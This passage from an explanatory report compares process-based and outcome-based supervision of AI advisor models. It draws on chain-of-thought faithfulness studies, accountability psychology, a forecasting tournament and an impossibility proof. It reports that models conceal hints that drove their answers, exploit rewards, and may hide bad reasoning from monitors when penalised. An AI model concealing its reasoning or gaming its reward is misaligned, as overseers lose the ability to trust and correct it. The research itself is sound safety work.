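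R1's reasoning is wordy as well as hard to read, so the extra detail may be what helped the models. The models were small, the questions were all of one type, and each participant saw only five examples. The models also learned by imitation, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if developers rewarded clear reasoning. Bhambri and colleagues recommend using raw reasoning for training and producing explanations for people separately. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), a companion paper, found that reasoning with verifiably correct steps wasn't the best training material either.

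*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about what legibility is. Kirchner and colleagues measured whether a weaker judge could tell right solutions from wrong ones, while Bhambri and colleagues asked people how clear the reasoning seemed. The second measure is closer to approval, because an argument can be easy to follow and still mislead.

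### Does the reasoning show what produced the answer?

To test faithfulness, researchers often ask a model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint such as a user's suggestion that the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably influenced it, and faithful reasoning should mention the hint. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) used this test and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, according to Young (2026) in *Lie to Me*. Training on correct answers raised these rates only modestly before they levelled off. When training taught a model to exploit hints for a higher reward, its reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

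Young ran the same kind of test on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models acknowledged between 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of the hints that influenced their answers. A model's family and training method predicted its score better than its size did. By a simple keyword count, the models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their final answers, so a user who sees only the answer would usually not learn about the hint. The exact figures depend on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgement. In earlier work by Young, three methods gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points on the same cases.

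Some evidence suggests that training for approval makes models less faithful. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that models trained to reason were much more likely than ordinary chatbots to describe the hints that influenced them. Another experiment suggested that using reward models makes responses less faithful, which may help explain the difference.

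But rewarding results doesn't guarantee faithful reasoning either (*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, 2026). In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026), training small models only on outcomes led to more unfaithful steps in reasoning that reached correct answers.

Researchers have also tried to reward faithfulness directly, with mixed results. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) rewarded vision-language models only when the answer was right and the reasoning was consistent with it, but the models learned shortcuts. *Why2Speak* (2026) rewarded models when their decisions depended on their written reasoning, but faithfulness didn't improve, possibly because a model could earn the reward by depending on the presence of text, regardless of its content. *FaithRL* (2026) had more success rewarding faithfulness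 at each step, which reduced hallucinations by 4.7 percentage points and raised correctness by 1.6 on questions that require several facts. However, fewer hallucinations don't prove that the written reasoning produced the answer.

Hint tests look for omissions, so they can miss whatever is useful in an explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanation of one decision helps an observer predict its decision in a similar case. Their score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

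score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an observer predicts 80% of decisions correctly without the explanation and 85% with it, the score is 0.05 / 0.20 = 25%. Across 18 models, scores ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations were also more useful than those of other models, even stronger ones, which suggests that models have some information about how they make decisions.

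Between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five observers, which were AI models, made the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. Many people would approve of the principle it gave, but the principle doesn't explain both decisions.

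Developers' own reports on their newest models give more reason for concern. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, reviewed what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published by October 2026 about their models' written reasoning, or chain of thought. OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models, and that the model could do many more tasks without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic's tests still found unfaithful reasoning, though less in its more powerful models. None of the three companies publishes a full set of faithfulness tests, and no single test catches every kind of unfaithfulness. Davies and Bearman also warn that penalising visible bad reasoning can lead a model to hide it instead of changing its behaviour.

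### Better-equipped reviewers and separate judges

Supporters of process supervision can reply that these are problems with weak judges. If better tools helped the reviewers in the opening example cut their approval rate for wrong answers to 20%, they would approve 760 answers, and 95% of those would be right. Chandna and colleagues' corrected experiment supports this reply, because the judge there could read the passage.

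Kirchner and colleagues' work also supports it. In one variant, they rewarded the prover for convincing the verifier, whether or not its answers were right. They stopped each round once the prover's accuracy on the training problems fell below 20%. Larger verifiers generally needed fewer rounds of retraining before the prover could train for 8,000 steps without its accuracy falling that far. But the researchers found no significant improvement in how well people could judge solutions from this variant, though that test had design flaws.

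An AI judge's accuracy also depends on how it is rewarded. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025) compared several ways of training AI judges to find errors. Judges rewarded only for correct verdicts did worse than judges trained without reinforcement learning. The only version that consistently did better received an extra reward for catching errors and a penalty for missing them.

Developers can also let a judge read the reasoning without letting its verdict affect the reward. Training then doesn't directly reward making bad reasoning look good, so the judge's approval should stay about as informative as before. But nothing in the reward keeps the reasoning readable. Kirchner and colleagues' first model became unintelligible without anyone grading its reasoning, and a judge would struggle to evaluate text it can't follow. Keeping the verdict out of the reward also wouldn't help with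 a model that can do a task without writing down its reasoning.

Companies have found it hard to keep models' reasoning separate from the reward. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic accidentally exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the reward in about 8% of training episodes, and this was at least the second such incident. OpenAI discovered that AI graders had been able to read its recent models' reasoning during some of their training. It published evidence that this hadn't made the reasoning harder to monitor, and Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with its analysis.

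## Choosing how to supervise an advisor model

Employers had to decide whether to judge experts by their methods or their results long before AI developers faced a similar choice. In short laboratory experiments, people who expected to explain their methods often made better judgments. In a ten-month forecasting tournament, people judged by accuracy did better, and their lead grew over time. For an AI advisor, the choice depends mainly on whether good evidence about results arrives in time and whether reviewers can recognise good reasoning. Developers can also judge a model by both. Surveys of what the public accepts are little help in deciding whether to reward methods or results.

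### Experts who answer for their methods or their results

In psychology, people are accountable when they expect to have to justify what they do. Process accountability means that evaluators judge how people reach a decision, while outcome accountability means that they judge only the result.

In 1996, Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates asked people to judge other people's attitudes. Some expected an interview about their methods (process accountability), and others could earn a bonus for accuracy (outcome accountability). Process accountability improved calibration (how well stated probabilities match how often things are true) in one experiment and the ability to tell cases apart in another, but it didn't improve overall accuracy. Process accountability also led people to use more irrelevant information. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at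 a baseball player, because it adds pressure without guidance.

Three experiments by Bart de Langhe, Stijn van Osselaer and Berend Wierenga (2011) suggest that the benefit of process accountability depends on the task. It made people more accurate when they could add up separate clues, such as the size and location of a flat they were valuing. When the clues combined in a more complicated way, the experiments found no difference in accuracy, although *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* by Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014) describes outcome accountability as better on that task.

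*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews the wider research on when accountability reduces people's biases, has no effect or makes them worse. In an interview with Beck (2017), Tetlock said that "only quite specialized, carefully crafted forms of accountability" make people more self-critical. It helps if they respect their audience, don't know its views and don't feel they have to defend what they said before.

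People who know their audience's views can give it what it wants. *Do the Right Thing*, a study of advertising professionals, describes how an agency's researchers tend to favour the analytical style of their supervisors, while its creative staff favour empathy and personal judgment.

Patil and colleagues think the laboratory experiments made process accountability look better than it is in the workplace. Most researchers didn't tell participants what counted as a good method, so the safest strategy was to think carefully. Real organisations publish rules that employees can follow without thinking. Being interviewed may also have made participants feel that the researchers valued their views, while those working for a bonus often met nobody.

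### The forecasting tournament

In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) tested both kinds of accountability over a much longer period. From August 2014 to June 2015, 1,850 people in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency gave probabilities for up to 137 events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. Everyone first took a 90-minute course on forecasting methods, such as checking how often similar events had happened. The researchers then randomly assigned people to be judged on process, on accuracy or equally on both.

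Half of the process score came from behaviour that had predicted accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources. The other half came from fellow forecasters, who rated how useful the written reasoning was and how well it applied what the course taught.

The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, it is:

Brier score = (forecast for yes − result for yes)² + (forecast for no − result for no)²

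The result is 1 for what happened and 0 for what didn't, so a perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst scores 2. A forecast of 75% for an event that happens scores (0.75 − 1)² + (0.25 − 0)² = 0.125.

| What forecasters answered for | Brier score of the group's average forecasts | How often a forecaster's comment led a reader to change a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |
| Process and outcome | 0.297 | 9.9% |
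| Outcome | 0.277 | 8.2% |

The accuracy gap is modest. On yes-or-no questions, someone who always gave the right answer a 63% chance would score about 0.277, compared with about 0.330 for someone who always gave it 59%. Between individual forecasters, the average gap was only 0.018. This gap was close to zero on early questions and grew on later ones, which suggests that people judged by results learned more over time.

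In all three groups, forecasters who reported using the methods the course taught were more accurate. But the process group, which had the strongest incentive to use those methods, did worst.

Part of the gap may come from the study's design. People judged by outcome received scores about three times a month, while those judged by process received them once a month. Among people working alone, 86% of the outcome group stayed to the end, compared with 78% of the process group. Chang and colleagues also tested only one version of each system and acknowledge that better guidelines or feedback might have helped the process group. People held accountable for neither outcome nor process scored much worse, at 0.411, but the researchers hadn't randomly assigned them or given them the course.

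The process group's comments were more persuasive. When readers changed a forecast, the change was an improvement 85% of the time, and the average gain was similar for both groups' comments. If that 85% applies to each group, 1,000 readings of the process group's comments would improve about 90 forecasts and worsen 16, compared with 70 and 12 for the outcome group. An advisor who mainly informs other people's decisions could therefore do more good under process accountability, even if her own forecasts are slightly worse. But because the average gain was similar, the extra persuasiveness isn't evidence of better reasoning.

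### Where the comparison with model training fails

Forecasters held accountable for their process can still learn from results. Those in the tournament found out how each question resolved, and most presumably wanted to be right whatever their score measured. A model trained only on approval of its steps gets no feedback on outcomes.

The psychological explanations don't apply well to AI models either. Researchers think outcome accountability can harm people's judgment by making them anxious, while expecting an interview encourages them to think harder. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behaviour more likely without any anxiety or wish to impress.

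A flawed score is more dangerous when it is used to train a model than when it is used to assess human forecasters. Chang and colleagues didn't tell forecasters exactly which behaviours they counted, and few people would have worked it out in ten months. Over many thousands of scored attempts, a model can learn to raise its score without being given the formula. If comments with more links score higher, training will make the model add more links, whether or not they help anyone.

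The outcome group somewhat resembles a model that first learns from examples of human reasoning and is then rewarded for results. But the tournament is weak evidence that the first stage helps, because among people judged by accuracy, those who hadn't taken the course (0.269) did about as well as those who had (0.277).

### Four questions about the task

Before choosing what to reward, developers need to know whether anyone can observe the result of the advice, how soon and how clearly they can observe it, whether a model could game it, and whether reviewers can tell good reasoning from bad.

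**Can anyone observe the result?** In bail cases, courts can observe the result only for defendants they release. If developers rewarded a bail advisor whenever no new arrest followed its recommendation, recommending jail would always earn the full reward, so training would push the model towards recommending jail for everyone.

**How soon and how clearly does it arrive?** Suppose a hospital wants to find out which of two advisors is better, when one is right 80% of the time and the other 90%. It accepts a 5% risk of declaring a difference where there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one. If each advisor handles different cases, the number each one needs is roughly:

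n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.8)² = 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 196

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to a two-sided 5% significance level and 80% power. At 20 resolved cases a year for each advisor, the comparison takes ten years, and developers will have replaced both models many times by then.

| Accuracy of the two advisors | Cases needed for each | At 20 cases a year | At 1,000 cases a year |
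|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 90% | 59 | 3 years | 3 weeks |
| 80% and 90% | 196 | 10 years | 10 weeks |
| 85% and 90% | 682 | 34 years | 8 months |
| 88% and 90% | 3,834 | 192 years | 4 years |

A hospital can save time by giving both advisors the same cases. It would still need about 200 cases if the advisors err independently, but only about 80 if the better advisor errs only on cases the weaker one also gets wrong. Comparing one advisor with a known benchmark of 80% is easier still, though the 36 cases mentioned in the section on investors give only about an even chance of a clear result.

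Random errors in the reward are less of a problem in training than consistent ones, because they tend to cancel out over enough cases. If the reward always favours jail, for example, the model learns the wrong thing however many cases there are.

**Can a model game its supervision?** In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers describe how the food company H. J. Heinz paid division managers bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before. The managers produced steady growth by changing the timing of shipments and paying early for services, at a cost to the company. Intelligence managers could likewise raise their accuracy scores by taking on easier questions or counting errors as "almost right". People also game process rules by filling in the right forms to look rigorous.

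Patil and colleagues report that managers tend to want outcome accountability for people they distrust, because they think methods are easier to fake than results. Ought also starts from distrust but argues for process supervision, because a capable model might tamper with the measure of success. Both can be right about different tasks, since a program that checks mathematical proofs is hard to fool but a customer satisfaction score is easy to inflate.

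Such judgments can also reflect people's politics. When Americans read that teachers had manipulated test scores, liberals mostly blamed the scoring system, while conservatives saw a reason for stricter scoring. The reactions reversed when they read that corporate managers had manipulated figures on the advancement of minorities. According to *Accountability and Ideology*, by Tetlock, Vieider and colleagues, managers agree more when there is clear evidence of how trustworthy employees are and how closely effort is linked to success. Developers can collect similar evidence by trying to game a reward themselves before training a model on it.

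Developers can test whether reviewers can tell good reasoning from bad by giving them reasoning from cases with known answers. If reviewers approve wrong answers nearly as often as right ones, their approval is almost useless as a reward. Developers need to repeat the test as training continues, because training for approval can make wrong answers more convincing.

### Diagnosis, bail, investment and policy

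| Advice | Can people observe the result? | How soon and how clearly? | How could a model game it? | Can reviewers judge the reasoning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Often, through tests or follow-up | Days to months, fairly clearly | Matching what doctors record, even when they are wrong | Sometimes |
| Bail | Only for released defendants | Months, fairly clearly | Recommending jail | Often poorly |
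| Investment | Yes | Daily, but with a lot of noise | Taking rare but very large risks | Fairly well for fees and diversification |
| Long-range policy | Rarely | Years or decades, if ever | Making vague forecasts | Only in part |

The case for outcome-based supervision is strongest in diagnosis, provided the results come from realistic conditions. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes a tool from the health software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. A developer who rewarded the internal score would have reinforced predictions that failed in hospitals, so at least some of the results should come from hospitals not used in training.

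Developers can reward a bail model for correctly predicting what released defendants do and leave courts to decide how much risk justifies jail. The model may still be wrong about the kinds of defendants whom judges rarely release. But rewarding it for judges' approval is a poor alternative, because most judges in the bail study did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it.

Leaving the threshold to the courts also makes it visible. Tetlock and Mellers point out that equally skilled analysts will make different errors if one of them tolerates more false alarms to avoid missing a threat. Public anger after a released defendant commits a crime may lead judges to jail more people without improving their ability to tell who is dangerous.

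Investment results are easy to observe, but it can take a century of returns to distinguish a skilled manager from a lucky one. Developers should therefore judge investment advice more by process, such as whether it keeps costs low and spreads risk. Financial firms already combine process and outcome in rules on risk-adjusted return on capital, which limit the risks traders can take and reward returns within those limits. Tetlock and Mellers note that a trader who makes "too much money" by breaking the limits can lose his job.

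Long-range policy advice is the hardest to score. Tetlock and Mellers list seven common objections to judging such forecasts by results. For example, a warning can prevent the disaster it predicts, nobody can check a forecast about a policy that the government never adopted, and deadlines can be arbitrary. Tetlock and Mellers ask whether an expert who said in 1988 that the Soviet Union would collapse within ten years, but not within five, was wrong or deserves praise for coming much closer than the consensus. They think rough measures can still be better than none. Yet in 2007, most of the US intelligence agencies' eight standards for analysts dealt with how to analyse and present evidence, and only one concerned accuracy.

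Developers could train a policy advisor on questions that resolve within a year or two, like those in the tournament, but the skill may not carry over to longer-term ones. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable results and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.

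These first results don't show that outcome-based training caused the gap, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to update them with newer models. But they are a good reason not to judge a policy advisor by its scores in mathematics or programming. They also show that expert approval can be informative on open-ended work, at least when the experts have time to read the work and it is bad enough.

### Combining process and results

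In the tournament, people judged on both process and outcome made individual forecasts about as accurate as the outcome group's, and their comments were nearly as persuasive as the process group's. But Patil and colleagues warn that people with two competing goals often concentrate on one. Adding approval and correctness together in a model's reward carries a similar risk. If approval is easier to raise, training may raise it without improving correctness.

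Developers can avoid this by using process and results for different purposes, as MONA does when it rewards final decisions for being correct but not the earlier steps. They can also train a model on approved steps and use results only to audit it. Audits need many cases. In the example where training cut the share of approved answers that were right from 90% to just under 84%, an auditor would need about 450 approved answers from before training and 450 from after to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

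An audit also loses value if developers keep changing the model until it passes. Suppose an inadequate model has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If developers try 20 inadequate versions and the audits are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). A second audit with new cases would catch most of the versions that passed by luck.

Developers can instead reward a model for results and have someone else check its explanation. This keeps the accuracy that outcome rewards bring and, unlike an audit, can catch a mistake before anyone acts on the advice. It works best where checking is much easier than solving, as with a mathematical proof. For other advice, the explanation may not reflect the model's actual reasons. If a letter names an old debt as the reason for refusing a loan, the bank could test this by removing the debt from a copy of the application, which should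 make approval more likely. Developers also have to keep the checker's verdict out of the reward, which AI companies have found hard to ensure.

Organisations can also add an appeals process when they deploy a model. Suppose a bank refuses 500 of 1,000 loan applications, and that 50 refusals and 50 approvals are wrong. Half of the 50 wrongly refused applicants appeal, and reviewers correct 20 of those 25 decisions. Of the 450 rightly refused applicants, 90 also appeal, and reviewers wrongly approve 9 of them. Total errors fall from 100 to 89.

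That is a small improvement for the bank but a large one for the 20 people who get their loans. Appeals also give developers new evidence about wrongly refused loans, but not about wrongly granted ones, because nobody appeals against an approval. A model retrained on successful appeals alone would gradually approve too many people.

### What public acceptance implies for training

Most of the evidence about acceptance concerns what people see when an organisation uses a system, such as a hearing, a letter with reasons or a doctor who makes the final decision. An organisation can add any of these to a model trained entirely on results, and it could also train a model on approved steps and show users only the verdict. The fact that people want advice they can follow therefore does not by itself show that developers should reward recognisable reasoning.

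Research on employees suggests that such additions can work. *High procedural fairness* cites more than 40 studies in which a good result mattered less to people's support for a decision or an organisation when they considered the procedure fair. A company that wants people to tolerate unwelcome decisions may therefore have more success with a fair appeal than with a different reward.

The inference is stronger when people want something that an organisation can't add afterwards. Some participants in Keswani and colleagues' survey preferred AI that reasons like a human, and a well-written letter about a model that reasons differently would not give them that. Someone who wants to know the real reasons for a refusal also needs a model whose reasoning others can recover, and training can make that reasoning easier or harder to recover. Even then, a preference shows only that people would value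 this kind of training, not that it would produce better advice.

Explanations added at deployment can also lead people to accept advice that doesn't deserve it. German participants, for example, saw a refusal as fairer when it came with an empty reason. So an organisation that adds explanations to make people accept its advice still has to check the advice itself.

### A proof about accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

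Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, proved that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning at the same time. All three terms have strict definitions, so the result does not necessarily rule out a capable advisor that people can rely on. An accurate system never gives a wrong answer, though it may decline to answer. People trust a system if they assume it is accurate. A system has human-level reasoning if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

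The proof adapts famous arguments by Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing. Take a system A that predicts whether computer programs eventually stop. Someone writes a program G, which runs A on G's own code and then does the following:

- If A's answer is "G stops", G runs forever.
- If A gives any other answer or declines to answer, G stops.

If A answered "G stops", it would be wrong. An accurate A therefore never gives this answer, which means G does stop. Anyone who assumes A is accurate can prove this, but A can't give the correct answer. Developers could build a new version of A that handles G, but then somebody could write a similar program about that version.

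This simple form of the argument assumes that A always finishes running. Panigrahy and Sharan also prove versions for systems that use randomness, for planning problems and, under some conditions, for checking whether a program ever does something harmful.

The result depends heavily on the definition of human-level reasoning. One unsolved problem is enough to fail it, so G alone could disqualify a system that diagnosed every patient correctly. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their result concerns the worst case and that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

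The definition of accuracy is also far stricter than a hospital needs. A doctor can sensibly rely on an advisor that is right 90% of the time without assuming that it never errs. But relaxing the definition doesn't remove the problem. In another version of the theorem, the system's probabilities only have to be within 25 percentage points of the truth, yet the system still always declines to answer for some program that provably stops with a probability of at least 99%.

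More importantly, G refers to A. The human has an advantage because her answer doesn't affect what G does, and a different AI system would have the same advantage. A program can also refer to a person in this way. If it runs forever when Alice says it will stop, and stops otherwise, Alice can't correctly say it will stop, though everyone else can. So the theorem isn't evidence that humans reason better than machines in general, and Panigrahy and Sharan don't claim that it is.

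The theorem also gives developers no reason to prefer either process-based or outcome-based supervision, because it applies however they trained the system and whether people trust the system because of a mathematical proof or a good track record.

Ordinary advice is rarely about anything like G. A tumour, for example, doesn't change in response to a diagnosis. The closest cases are forecasts that affect what they predict, such as a warning that prevents the disaster it predicts. If an advisor announces that a road will be empty, drivers may fill it, and if it announces a traffic jam, they may stay away. An advisor that must never be wrong would have to say nothing. But it could often avoid the problem by forecasting how many drivers will come after hearing the forecast. This doesn't work for G, which does the opposite of whatever A predicts.
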